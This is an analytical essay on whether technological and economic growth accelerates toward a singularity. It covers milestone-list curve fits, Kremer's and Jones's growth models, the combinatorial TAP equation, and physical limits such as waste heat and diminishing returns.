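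To turn a list into a curve, researchers measure the gap between each event and the next, then divide 1 by the gap to get a rate in events per year. They plot the rate against the time before the present on doubly logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Both lists give roughly a straight line that falls as the events get older. Its slope is −1, so the rate is inversely proportional to the time left before some date. If t is the calendar year, the earlier fits that Bellina and colleagues report are:

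- Modis and Kurzweil: 2.054/(2029 − t) events per year
- Panov: 1.886/(2027 − t) events per year

In both cases, the wait for the next event is about half the time left before the rate of events becomes infinite. The Modis–Kurzweil formula puts that date at 2029. It gives one event every 487 years when 1,000 years remain and one every 49 years when 100 remain.

### How a steady history can seem to accelerate

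The main objection is that people may choose fewer events from the more distant past. In a world where exactly one important event has happened every year for two million years, nothing has accelerated. A historian there can't list every event and knows more about recent ones, so she picks the events of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years ago, and keeps doubling until 1,048,576 years ago, which gives her 21 events.

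| Age of event (years) | Gap to the next event on her list (years) | Apparent rate (events per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 0.0000019 |

The apparent rate is always 2 divided by the age, which is a perfectly straight line with a slope of −1. The 2 is also close to the 2.054 and 1.886 in the fits to the real lists. If she had tripled the ages instead, the 2 would have been 1.5 and the slope would have been the same. Her curve reaches infinity in her own present, and a historian who used her method a thousand years earlier would have found a curve that reached infinity in his.

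The real lists seem to group old events more coarsely than recent ones. The Modis–Kurzweil list puts complex cells, sex, photosynthesis, atmospheric oxygen and plate tectonics into a single milestone two billion years ago, but it puts Athenian democracy and the fall of Rome, less than a thousand years apart on the list, into separate milestones. Panov counts the collapse of the communist bloc and the origin of life as one event each. History may well have sped up, but this grouping could produce the same line even if it hadn't.

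Defenders reply that independently made lists produce much the same curve, but the imaginary world shows that such agreement doesn't establish that the acceleration is real. A second historian there could choose the events of 3, 6, 12 and 24 years ago, and so on. He would have no event in common with the first, but his apparent rate would also be 2 divided by the age. The two would agree on an acceleration that never happened, because both chose events more sparsely from the distant past in the same way.

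The real lists also overlap heavily. All but two of Panov's 20 events have at least a rough counterpart on the other list. The exceptions are the symmetrical stone tools of 400,000 years ago and the end of the communist bloc. Both lists follow a familiar outline of history, from the Cambrian explosion through farming and writing to the Industrial Revolution. They differ more in their dates. Panov dates the discovery of fire to 600,000 to 700,000 years ago, while the other list dates its domestication to 325,000 years ago. A twofold error barely shows on logarithmic axes that cover billions of years.

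A count that follows a fixed rule would be a better test, because it doesn't depend on which inventions a historian remembers. Bellina and colleagues also looked at American patents from 1800 to 2020. The number grew rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that, with no date at which it would become infinite. However, patents reflect law and business as well as invention.

### How much the date is worth

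Bellina and colleagues conclude that a reliable date for the singularity is almost impossible to estimate. When they refitted the lists, the Modis–Kurzweil date moved from 2029 to about 2058, give or take 18 years. Panov's moved from 2027 to 2016, which had already passed. They attribute this partly to the choice of where the data end. They cite a similar problem with forecasts from population figures, which would have put the singularity 300 years ahead in Charlemagne's time and 30 years ahead in Napoleon's.

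The 2058 date may have a simpler problem. Bellina and colleagues count the ages on the Modis–Kurzweil list back from 2020, which puts the structure of DNA and the transistor at about 1970 and the sequencing of the human genome at about 2015. But the transistor dates from 1947, the structure of DNA from 1953, and the first drafts of the genome from around 2000. The ages make more sense counted back from 2000, and the same fit would then give about 2038.

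Bellina and colleagues also argue that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous, when real events happen one by one. They calculate the next milestones step by step and get 2045 and 2065, so their sequence continues past the supposed singularity. But the gaps in their calculation are about 45, 30 and 20 years, each about a third shorter than the last. If the gaps keep shrinking at this rate, they add up to only about 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would occur between 1970 and about 2103. Using steps of a fixed length, such as a year, would avoid the infinity, but using steps that each last until the next event only postpones it.

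Their other argument is stronger. They model milestones as new combinations of things that already exist, an idea they take from Kauffman, and they leave out every outside limit, including resource shortages. We therefore can't use the date at which such a model reaches infinity to predict when a real shortage would slow growth, or whether a new technology would arrive in time to prevent it.

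## When feedback between knowledge and resources speeds up growth

Several economists and physicists have included resources in their models of growth. In these models, knowledge speeds up its own growth only if it brings in enough resources and those resources contribute enough to producing more knowledge. People could in principle measure both conditions.

### The feedback exponent

Let K be the knowledge in a society and R the resources it can use to find out more, such as food, energy or people's time. A simple model is:

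dK/dt = a Kᶠ Rᵐ

The left-hand side is the knowledge added per year, and a is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent f describes how much existing knowledge helps people to find more. If f is 1, doubling their knowledge doubles what they find in a year with the same resources. If f is 0.5, they find about 41 per cent more. The exponent m describes the effect of resources in the same way.

Knowledge also wins resources, as when a better plough brings in more grain. If R = Kᵇ, then b describes how strongly resources respond to knowledge, and the two equations combine:

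dK/dt = a Kˢ, where s = f + bm

Here s is the feedback exponent, and knowledge, K, grows at a proportional rate of a Kˢ⁻¹. If s is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge grows. If s is 1, the rate stays constant. If s is above 1, the rate rises and K reaches infinity at a finite date.

In the table, K starts at 1 and a is 0.01, so growth always starts at 1 per cent a year.

| Feedback exponent s | K at year 100 | Growth rate at year 100 | K at year 200 |
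|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.67% a year | 4 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1% a year | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2% a year | infinite |

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that growth reaches infinity in a finite time if the exponent is even slightly above 1. That time can be very long, however. With s at 1.01, the first doubling takes 69.1 years, compared with 69.3 for exponential growth, and the formula reaches infinity only after 10,000 years. Any society's conditions are very unlikely to stay the same for that long.

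We can't tell from s alone which link is speeding up growth. Suppose f is 0.5 and bm is 1, so s is 1.5, and resources stop growing at year 100, perhaps because farmers have run out of land. K is 4 at that point. It would have reached infinity at year 200 if resources had kept growing, but instead it reaches only 16 by then, and its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent a year. If f had been 1.5 and resources had made no difference, K would have followed the same curve up to year 100, but the halt in resource growth would not have affected it.

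More resources don't always speed up growth. In Verhulst's equation, know-how that keeps raising the population ceiling can hold the growth rate close to its maximum, r, so the population grows exponentially at best. Johansen and Sornette instead make the growth rate proportional to the gap between the ceiling and the population. If the ceiling rises more than in proportion to the population, the population reaches infinity at a finite date. But they assume that extra room always makes people multiply faster, even though the number of children a woman can have is limited.

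### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a loop of this kind from people, technology and land. He starts with output:

Y = A pᵅ T¹⁻ᵅ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is the number of people, T is the amount of land and α is a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land doesn't change, so we can set T at 1 and ignore it. Because α is below 1, doubling the number of people on the same land produces less than twice as much. With α at 2/3, output rises by 59 per cent. Output per person, y, is:

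y = A/p¹⁻ᵅ

Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until people have only enough to maintain their numbers. In the simple version of the model, population adjusts at once, so income per person always stays at this subsistence level, ȳ. Putting ȳ in place of y gives:

p¹⁻ᵅ = A/ȳ

When α is 2/3, doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people. If we take the growth rates of both sides, we find that technology grows at 1 − α times the rate of population, so population grows three times as fast as technology.

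His last assumption is about ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another farmer from using it. Economists call such goods "nonrival". Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them all. If g is the research productivity of each person:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

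Combining this with the previous result gives:

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, a population's relative growth rate is proportional to its size. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, give the example of a population that rises from 10 million to 100 million. There are ten times as many people and they multiply at ten times the rate, so the number added each year is a hundred times larger.

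The acceleration depends on the assumption that more people produce more ideas. Korotayev and Malkov show that if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of the number of people, population would grow exponentially. If technology never improved, population would level off, much like a logistic curve.

The feedback exponent in Kremer's model is 4 when growth is measured by technology, because f and m are both 1 and b is 3, since population rises with the cube of technology. The exponent is 2 when growth is measured by population. Cubing a measure changes the exponent but never moves it across 1, so both measures show accelerating growth. A more drastic change of measure can change the kind of growth, as with the workshop, which has an exponent of 0 for techniques but 1 for possible products.

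### Crowding, cooperation and contact

Scarcity plays a different part in Kremer's model than in Hall's argument. In the model, a shortage of land keeps people poor, but they invent more because there are more of them, not because they are hungrier. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that people adopt new methods when the old ones can no longer support the population, which is closer to Hall's view. Kremer objects that income and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. If need were the main cause of invention, people would have made less effort to invent as they got richer.

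Korotayev and Malkov recount that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had proposed almost the same population equation in 1960 but explained it by cooperation. People who can communicate may form coalitions instead of competing, until humanity is almost a single player in a game against nature.

Kremer's model also depends on contact between populations. A connected population of ten million would grow ten times as fast as ten isolated populations of a million each. Korotayev and Malkov argue that most people have lived in one connected system for thousands of years, because the plough, the wheel and ironworking spread across Eurasia and North Africa. The few thousand people of Tasmania were not part of it. Contact also explains why Kremer's model doesn't imply that large countries are richer. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was better able to use what people elsewhere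 had invented.

A sudden increase in population might slow invention by making everyone poorer. Kremer calculates that, with a third of output going to land, this would happen only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In the long run, though, population in his model grows because technology has improved, so income doesn't have to fall.

### When richer people have fewer children

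The assumption that population growth keeps income at subsistence fails in modern times. If technology improves by 0.5 per cent a year and α is 2/3, population has to grow by 1.5 per cent a year to cancel the gain. If the rate of improvement rises to 1 per cent, population has to grow by 3 per cent. If it can grow by only 2 per cent, income per person starts rising by about a third of 1 per cent a year.

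In Kremer's fuller model, population growth rises with income up to a certain level and then falls. As people earn more, time spent on children costs them more in lost wages, and education may also lead them to have fewer children. If population growth in the example falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, income growth doubles to two-thirds of 1 per cent a year. People then get richer faster, which lowers population growth further. Rising income, rather than a shortage of food, slows population growth. Korotayev and Malkov put the turning point at roughly $3,000 to $3,500 a year per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices.

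The growth of technology then depends on f. If f is 1, technological growth speeds up while population grows and becomes exponential once population is constant. If f is below 1, the growth rate of technology keeps falling when population is constant. If rich people have too few children to replace themselves, the number of potential inventors shrinks and technological growth eventually slows for any value of f that Kremer considers plausible.

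### When ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones thinks that f is below 1. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses an equation for ideas that we can write as:

dA/dt = g pᵐ Aᶠ

Here p is the number of people looking for ideas. Jones sets m at 3/4, because people working at the same time sometimes discover the same thing. Doubling p then produces only 68 per cent more ideas.

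The proportional growth rate of technology is g pᵐ/A¹⁻ᶠ. If f is below 1 and the number of researchers is constant, this rate falls as technology improves. Ideas get harder to find in the sense that each further 1 per cent improvement takes more research. Earlier discoveries may still help researchers make new ones. If f is 0.5, the same number of researchers find more each year as knowledge accumulates, but not enough to keep the proportional growth rate from falling.

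Steady exponential growth then requires a growing number of researchers. If their number grows at rate n, technology eventually grows at rate mn/(1 − f). With m at 0.75, f at 0.5 and n at 1 per cent a year, technology grows at 1.5 per cent a year. If n falls to zero, the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero.

Jones's equation allows growth to accelerate if better technology always leads to more people. Kremer shows that the growth rate of population is then proportional to population raised to the power m − (1 − f)(1 − α). If each person adds the same absolute amount to technology however advanced it is, then f is 0 and m is 1. With α at 2/3, the power is 2/3, so growth still accelerates and reaches infinity at a finite date. With Jones's value of 3/4 for m, growth accelerates whenever f is above −1.25. Ideas could therefore get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration,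 as long as each improvement fed enough extra people.

Jones describes this as a race between technical progress and the diminishing returns from a fixed amount of land. If technical progress doesn't win, technology and population still grow for ever in his model, but there is never an industrial revolution.

Kremer also estimates f and m together, assuming that population's growth rate used to be proportional to population, and that modern technology grows by 2 per cent a year while population grows by 1 per cent. This gives 0.4 for f and 1.2 for m. The feedback exponent for technology is then 4 with the population loop and only 0.4 without it. I wouldn't put much weight on the separate values, because an m of 1.2 means that doubling the population more than doubles the flow of ideas, whereas Jones assumes that it less than doubles it. But they show how growth could accelerate for thousands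 of years and then stop accelerating without any change in how research works.

An f of 4, with no contribution from people, would give the same feedback exponent. Kremer rejects this possibility because the growth rate of technology would then have risen eightfold when technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and it didn't.

### Reinvestment and capital

Jones also includes the share of output that goes to inventors, which in his model equals the share of the workforce looking for ideas. His simulated economy produces about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BC. He attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, 4 to help from earlier ideas, and 245 to the larger share going to inventors. This fits the view that growth depends on reinvestment. However, Jones adjusted this share to make the model match the population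 figures exactly, so the 245 may partly reflect things the model leaves out.

Capital, such as machines and buildings, could replace population as the resource that knowledge helps to increase. Johansen and Sornette analyse a model in which the number of people is constant and a fixed share of output goes into new capital. If m now refers to capital used in research, their condition for reaching infinity is f + m > 1. With f at 0.5 and m at 0.7, knowledge and capital together produce accelerating growth that neither could produce alone. Presumably m would be higher if machines could do the research. The model doesn't limit energy or materials, though, so it can't show how long the acceleration would last.

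### New things from old ones

Stuart Kauffman's theory of the "adjacent possible" starts with the number of things that exist. The adjacent possible is everything that people, or nature, could make from them in one more step. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study its mathematical form (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"):

Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + q₂ × (number of pairs) + q₃ × (number of sets of three) + …

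Mₜ is the number of different things at step t, and μ is the fraction of them that disappears at each step. q₂ is the fraction of pairs that yield something new, q₃ is the same fraction for sets of three, and so on up to the set of all Mₜ things. These fractions usually fall as the sets get larger, because it is harder to make five things work together than two.

Suppose people start with a stick and a stone, every combination works and nothing disappears. The one possible pair gives them an axe, so they have three things. Three things make three pairs and one set of three, so the next step brings the total to seven. The step after that gives 127, and the next about 10³⁸. This counts some things twice, since the stick and the stone make the same axe again at the second step. Removing the repeats gives 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷, which is nearly as explosive.

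If most combinations fail, growth explodes only after a long plateau. In simulations by Cortês and colleagues that start with two things, the explosion comes after 85 steps if one combination in 100 works, and after 7,800 steps if one in 10,000 does. The number of things barely grows for most of that time, because a few things can be combined in only a few ways. But each new thing at least doubles the number of combinations, so the wait for the next one at least halves.

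Combining things in pairs gives a feedback exponent of about 2, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of things. Sets of three give an exponent of about 3. When sets of every size count, growth eventually outpaces what any fixed exponent would produce.

Extinction only delays the explosion, unless its rate reaches a critical level. With two things at the start and a success rate of one in 100, that level is 0.5 per cent per step. At 1 per cent, everything eventually disappears. At 0.1 per cent, the explosion comes at step 94, compared with step 85 without extinction, and even at 0.4999 per cent it comes by step 686. Losses rise only in proportion to the number of things, while combinations rise much faster, so any small lead over extinction keeps growing and a lasting balance between the two is almost impossible.

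Cortês and colleagues also consider a version in which people can improve one thing without combining it with another. In their example, such improvements add 1 per cent per step, and only one combination in a million works. The number of things grows exponentially for about 210 steps, reaches about 17, and then explodes. It doubles three times during the exponential phase, with almost no warning of the explosion.

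The equation leaves out the people who have to try the combinations. With 127 things, there are about 10³⁸ combinations, and eight billion people each trying one every second would need hundreds of billions of billions of years to try them all. Long before that, the pace would depend on how many people were trying and how well they chose, so growth would again depend on the resources in Kremer's and Jones's models. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for future work.

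### How forgetting can prevent the explosion

Old inventions may also become less useful as ingredients for new ones. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) represents this by giving each invention a weight that falls as newer ones appear. In one version, the weight of an invention with n successors is proportional to 1/nᵞ, so a higher γ means faster ageing. If γ is 0.5, an invention with 100 successors has a tenth of the weight of an invention with one.

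If each new invention combines k older ones, the feedback exponent is k(1 − γ), for values of γ below 1. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). For inventions that combine two older ones, the three exponents in the earlier table correspond to these rates of ageing:

| Ageing γ | Feedback exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | infinite at a finite date |
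| 0.5 | 1 | exponential growth |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | slowing proportional growth |

In this version, very old inventions always keep a little weight. Solé and colleagues also try exponential ageing, in which the weight falls by the same proportion with each new invention. The usable stock then stops growing, because old inventions drop out of use as fast as new ones arrive. In their main example, it levels off at the equivalent of 500,000 brand-new inventions. Once the stock is constant, so is the number of possible combinations, and people add the same number of inventions every year. Growth looks hyperbolic at first but becomes linear, however many inventions each new one combines.

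Which kind of ageing is more realistic probably depends on the invention. Engineers still combine screws and wheels with the latest devices, but hardly anyone builds on the details of a 1980s fax machine.

### Did the authors choose the numbers to fit the curve?

The economist Arthur Diamond calls the TAP equation a "curve-fitting exercise" in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (revised January 2026). He is criticizing *Explaining Technology* (2023), by Roger Koppl, Kauffman and others. They use the equation to explain why the world economy hardly grew for thousands of years and then took off in the Industrial Revolution, which they call inevitable.

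Koppl and his colleagues set the chance that a plausible combination produces a valuable new good at 0.0006 per step. Two more fixed numbers determine what fraction of combinations is plausible, from about 0.7 per cent of pairs to 0.17 per cent of sets of four; larger sets are excluded. Diamond sees no evidence for these values except that they help to produce the right curve. The 2023 work presents the close fit of such simple assumptions as a strength, but Diamond replies that they fit because they were chosen to. He also quotes Cortês and colleagues, who admit that the equation's properties can "to some extent be tuned to best fit the circumstances".

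His objection to the limit of four is weaker. He points out that a pencil has at least five components: wood, paint, graphite, a metal band and an eraser. But the limit applies to each step, so a product made in several steps can have more than four parts. A manufacturer can join the band to the eraser first and then add the pair to the rest, as Simon's watchmaker built watches from modules.

The success rate is a more serious problem. In the simulations by Cortês and colleagues, making success 100 times rarer made the explosion take about 90 times as long to arrive. The success rate therefore largely determines when the explosion happens, so choosing a rate that produces an industrial revolution around 1800 doesn't explain why there was one then. Diamond adds that the rate surely depends on laws, funding and the persistence of inventors, and that bad enough institutions could reduce it to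 zero. A model with a fixed success rate can't represent these effects, whereas Jones's can, because it lets the share of output going to inventors change.

Diamond also doubts that the number of different goods is a good measure of knowledge. The assembly line was an important piece of knowledge, but Henry Ford used it to make more cars of the same kind. More recently, the smartphone has replaced a separate phone, camera and music player.

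The choice of equation can matter as much as the choice of numbers. Bellina and colleagues use combinations of every size for historical milestones but only pairs for population, arguing that reproduction involves pairs. This gives the same hyperbolic equation as Kremer's, but the reasoning is doubtful, because doubling a population quadruples the number of possible couples but not the number of births. Kremer derives the equation from ideas and food instead, so a good fit to population figures can't show which mechanism is right.

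Supporters of the TAP equation could answer Diamond by estimating the success rate from what inventors tried, including their failures, and then calculating when the explosion should have come. But inventors have presumably left few records of the combinations that didn't work.

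## The case that diminishing returns and physical limits slow growth

Models in which growth explodes usually leave out something that people would need more and more of, such as land, energy or time to try out ideas. Sceptics think these shortages matter more than the feedback that speeds growth up. Some argue that each improvement takes more effort than the last, and others that the planet can absorb only so much heat, however clever people become.

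### Modis's S-curves

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, applied this idea to the whole history of the universe in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He argued that complexity leads to more complexity, but only up to a limit, because a system with too many connections adapts badly.

He collected 302 milestones from 13 lists and merged them into 28, which he treated as equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a 50-year wait therefore adds, by definition, twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year wait.

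Modis then fitted a logistic curve and an exponential curve. Neither fitted badly, but the logistic fitted better. The logistic curve put the fastest change at around 1990 and the next three milestones at about 2038, 2083 and 2152. The exponential curve put those milestones at about 2013, 2020 and 2023, and all later ones before 2026, which didn't happen.

But Modis plotted complexity against the number of each milestone, not its date. In his exponential fit, each gap between milestones is slightly less than half the one before, so growth over calendar time is hyperbolic rather than exponential. The failure of that fit counts against a law of acceleration, but not against Hall's claim that knowledge grows exponentially.

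The evidence for a slowdown is thin, because it comes from the last few milestones. Modis dates modern physics, cars and aeroplanes to about 1900, DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy to about 1950, and the internet and the human genome to about 1995. The second gap is barely shorter than the first. Only one of the other 12 lists covered the twentieth century, so these dates are largely his own choice. If he had counted the microprocessor of 1971 separately, the gap after 1950 would have been 21 years, about what the exponential curve required, and the slowdown would have depended on a single gap. The forecast for 2038 has the same weakness, because it has already failed if gene editing or AI chatbots are as important as the internet.

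### Tainter's account of Rome

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a reason for growth to slow in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, and somebody has to feed and pay these people. They tend to start with effective solutions that need few resources, so later solutions need more and achieve less.

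Suppose that every army a kingdom raises consumes 10 units of grain a year. The first army secures 30 units, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. The kingdom's total net gain rises from 20 to 30, stays at 30, then drops to 25. The return on each new army starts falling with the second, but the total doesn't fall until the fourth.

Tainter's best-known case is the Western Roman Empire. Early Rome dealt with hostile neighbours by conquering them, which paid for itself and helped to fund further conquests. The plunder from Macedonia in 167 BC was so great that Rome stopped collecting its direct tax from citizens. By the first century AD, however, most of the remaining neighbours were either too poor to be worth conquering or too strong. Rome still had to guard a very long frontier, and it now had to pay for this from each year's harvest instead of the wealth that conquered peoples had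 saved.

This left little in reserve for emergencies. Emperors made their silver go further by putting less of it in each coin. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus, but by about AD 270 it contained less than 5 per cent. Around 300, after decades of invasion and civil war, Diocletian enlarged the army, roughly doubled the number of provinces and hired more officials to collect taxes. The empire survived, but its people paid more just to keep what they already had. Laws tied many farmers to the land so that they would keep paying taxes. By the fifth century, Tainter argues, many people in the West got so little for their taxes that they didn't have much reason to defend the empire. The simpler kingdoms that replaced it were cheaper to run.

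The Eastern Empire had similar institutions and lasted almost another thousand years. Tainter points out that it was richer and easier to defend, but that means the returns on complexity depend heavily on circumstances. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, describe the fall of the West as a local collapse within a wider reorganisation that strengthened the East. This is reasonable if the question is about humanity as a whole, but the local decline was severe, with the city of Rome's population falling from several hundred thousand to a few tens of thousands.

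Tainter's theory is difficult to test, because nobody recorded how much benefit each extra official brought. Tainter also accepts that a new source of energy can make complexity worthwhile again, as conquest did for Rome and fossil fuels have done since. A lasting slowdown therefore depends partly on whether people can keep finding more energy and using it safely.

### How long until waste heat warms the Earth?

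Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal, nuclear fission or a future fusion reactor. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts this heat at an average of about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with a warming effect of 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat would become dangerous only if energy use kept growing for centuries.

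The Earth has to radiate as much energy as it receives, and its radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. It absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin (15°C). In Balbi and Lingam's model, the waste heat Q that warms it by ΔT degrees is then:

Q = 238 × [(1 + ΔT/288)⁴ − 1]

Warming of 6°C takes about 20 watts per square metre, or 510 times today's waste heat. If energy use grows by 2 per cent a year, waste heat will reach that level in ln(510)/ln(1.02), or about 315, years. The table gives the time from 2022 at three growth rates.

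| Growth in energy use | Years until 6°C of warming | Years until 42°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 630 | 840 |
| 2% a year | 315 | 420 |
| 3% a year | 210 | 280 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C because, in some simulations, rapid warming of that size causes a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space. Their model leaves out atmospheric changes that might add to the warming, so the actual dates may be earlier.

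Technology can delay these limits, but not for long. If engineers somehow eliminated nine-tenths of the waste heat, growth of 2 per cent a year would restore it in 116 years. Solar panels do better than nuclear power because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. At best, the extra heat is about 30 per cent of the energy they produce, which delays 6°C of warming by about 60 years. But after about 460 years at the same growth rate, people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

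The physicist Thomas Murphy gets a similar result in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold per century, the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He offers this as proof that such growth must stop, not as a forecast. He expects it to stop within decades, as fossil fuels run down and population growth slows. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith accepted the basic point about heat, though he criticised Murphy's wider argument.

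### A distant ceiling and growth today

A limit on how much energy people can ever use on Earth barely affects how fast their use can grow now. If energy use followed Verhulst's equation, with a maximum growth rate of 2 per cent a year and a ceiling 510 times today's use, it would now be growing at 1.996 per cent a year. Balbi and Lingam's ceiling also does not depend on the growth rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles the time it takes to reach the ceiling.

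Diminishing returns, meaning a feedback exponent below 1, slow proportional growth from the start but never stop it. Evidence that research is getting harder therefore doesn't show that knowledge has a ceiling. A heat limit could also exist without progress slowing yet.

People may also go past a ceiling before they notice it. In Verhulst's equation, growth responds to scarcity at once. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report based on computer simulations of population, industry, farming, resources and pollution, allowed for delays in that response. Most of its simulations ended in collapse before 2100. Murphy, who defends the report, stresses that people live for decades, so a population can keep consuming too much long after the damage has begun. Critics reply that the simulations left out improvements in productivity.

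### Why growing cities need faster innovation

In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues compared cities of different sizes. They described each feature of a city with the formula Y = Y₀Nᵝ, where N is the population, Y₀ is a constant and β shows how quickly the feature grows with population. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* lists three cases:

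- β is below 1 for infrastructure such as roads, because people in large cities share it more efficiently.
- β is about 1 for individual needs such as housing and household electricity.
- β is above 1 for things that come from social contact, such as income and patents.

*Universities Scale Like Cities* gives an exponent of about 1.15 for economic output, so doubling a city's population multiplies its output by about 2.22 on average, which is 11 per cent more per person. In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) separate the effect of size from the local conditions that make a city richer or poorer than its size suggests.

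The 2007 work also included a model of growth, which Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, reproduce:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)Nᵝ − (R/E)N

Here Y₀Nᵝ is the amount of resources the city obtains each year, R is the upkeep of one person and E is the amount needed to add another. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up everything the city obtains, and growth stops. If β is above 1 and the city starts with a surplus, the surplus per person keeps rising and the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

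A real city would run out of resources first. A major innovation can prevent this by changing Y₀, R or E, which starts a new growth curve. But if β is still above 1, the new curve also reaches infinity in a finite time, and does so sooner because the city is now larger. The time available is roughly proportional to 1/Nᵝ⁻¹. With β at 1.15, if a city of one million has 100 years to find its next major innovation, a city of 10 million has about 71 years and a city of 100 million has about 50.

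### Burnout or a deliberate end to growth

Wong and Bartlett, who later defended the law of increasing functional information, suggest that the internet is turning the world into one giant city. That city would eventually need major innovations faster than people could produce them, and civilisation would collapse. They call this "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which people see the danger in time and put stability before growth. Neither kind of civilisation would spread across the galaxy, which might explain why nobody has found signs of aliens.

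They acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for the hypothesis and that it depends on several assumptions, including that the world as a whole behaves like a city. The exponents come mostly from comparing large and small cities, which doesn't show how one place changes as it grows. Cities can also attract people from elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do. Jackson and Criado-Perez similarly object that findings about cities may not apply to civilisations. They add that the exponents vary between countries. For example, crime rises less than proportionally with city size in India but more than proportionally in the United States.

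Another difficulty is that the innovations have to speed up only while N grows. Forecasters expect the world's population to stop growing within decades, and the intervals between innovations would then stop shrinking. Wong and Bartlett speculate that contacts between machines might replace contacts between people and raise β further. They calculate that if β is between 1 and 2, a civilisation could last for ever by meeting every deadline, while above 2 there would be a final date. But that result depends on how much N grows between innovations. If N grows tenfold each time, there would be a final date even with β at 1.15, because the intervals of 100, 71, 50 years and so on add up to only about 340 years.

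Their examples of partial awakenings include the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the moratorium on whaling, and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. In each case people restricted one dangerous activity while the world economy kept growing. These cases show that people can choose restraint, but agreeing to end growth would be much harder.

Dolgonosov (2020), in *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change*, also finds two possible outcomes: a stable population of over 10 billion or extinction. In his model, knowledge makes the population grow in proportion to the square of its size, while losses of knowledge reduce it in proportion to its size. Below a certain population, the losses are larger and the decline continues to zero. Warming raises the losses. The extinction result seems too bleak, because people lived for a very long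 time in small groups that needed much less knowledge. But a shrinking population would plausibly lose some of the knowledge that supported its former size.

### One S-curve after another

The usual reply to Modis is that a new S-curve can start when an old one levels off. His own paper gives this some support, since it describes seven successive S-curves in the rate of change, including one centred on the invention of writing and another on the steam engine. He drew them by eye because he had too few milestones to fit them properly. If an eighth curve follows, the peak he found around 1990 may be only the top of the seventh.

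However, new methods can't overcome every limit. People have moved from candles to gas lamps, incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs, and now get far more light from each watt. Murphy notes that LEDs are about ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, but that the theoretical limit for white light is only three times the efficiency of LEDs. If efficiency improves by 2.3 per cent a year, lamps will reach that limit in about 50 years, after which no invention can make them more efficient.

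Materials are often easier to substitute than energy. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, found that world aluminium use had grown much faster than energy use since about 1960, while lead use had grown more slowly. A manufacturer that runs short of one metal may be able to use another, but switching to another fuel doesn't remove the waste heat.

### Growth without more energy

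The value of what people produce can grow faster than the energy they use. Abbot and Malani express this with a simple identity:

growth in energy use = growth in population + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54 per cent a year and income per person by 1.73 per cent, while the energy used per unit of income fell by 1.2 per cent. Total energy use therefore grew by about 2.07 per cent a year. If population stopped growing and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year, and the heat limit would be an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 years away instead of about 300. If energy use stopped growing too, income per person could still rise by 1.2 per cent a year.

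The value produced per unit of energy could keep rising for a while, but at 1.2 per cent a year it would have to be 3.3 times as high after a century and about 150,000 times as high after a millennium. Some past improvement was also less impressive than it looked. Murphy cites a study that found much of Switzerland's apparent progress came from moving industry abroad.

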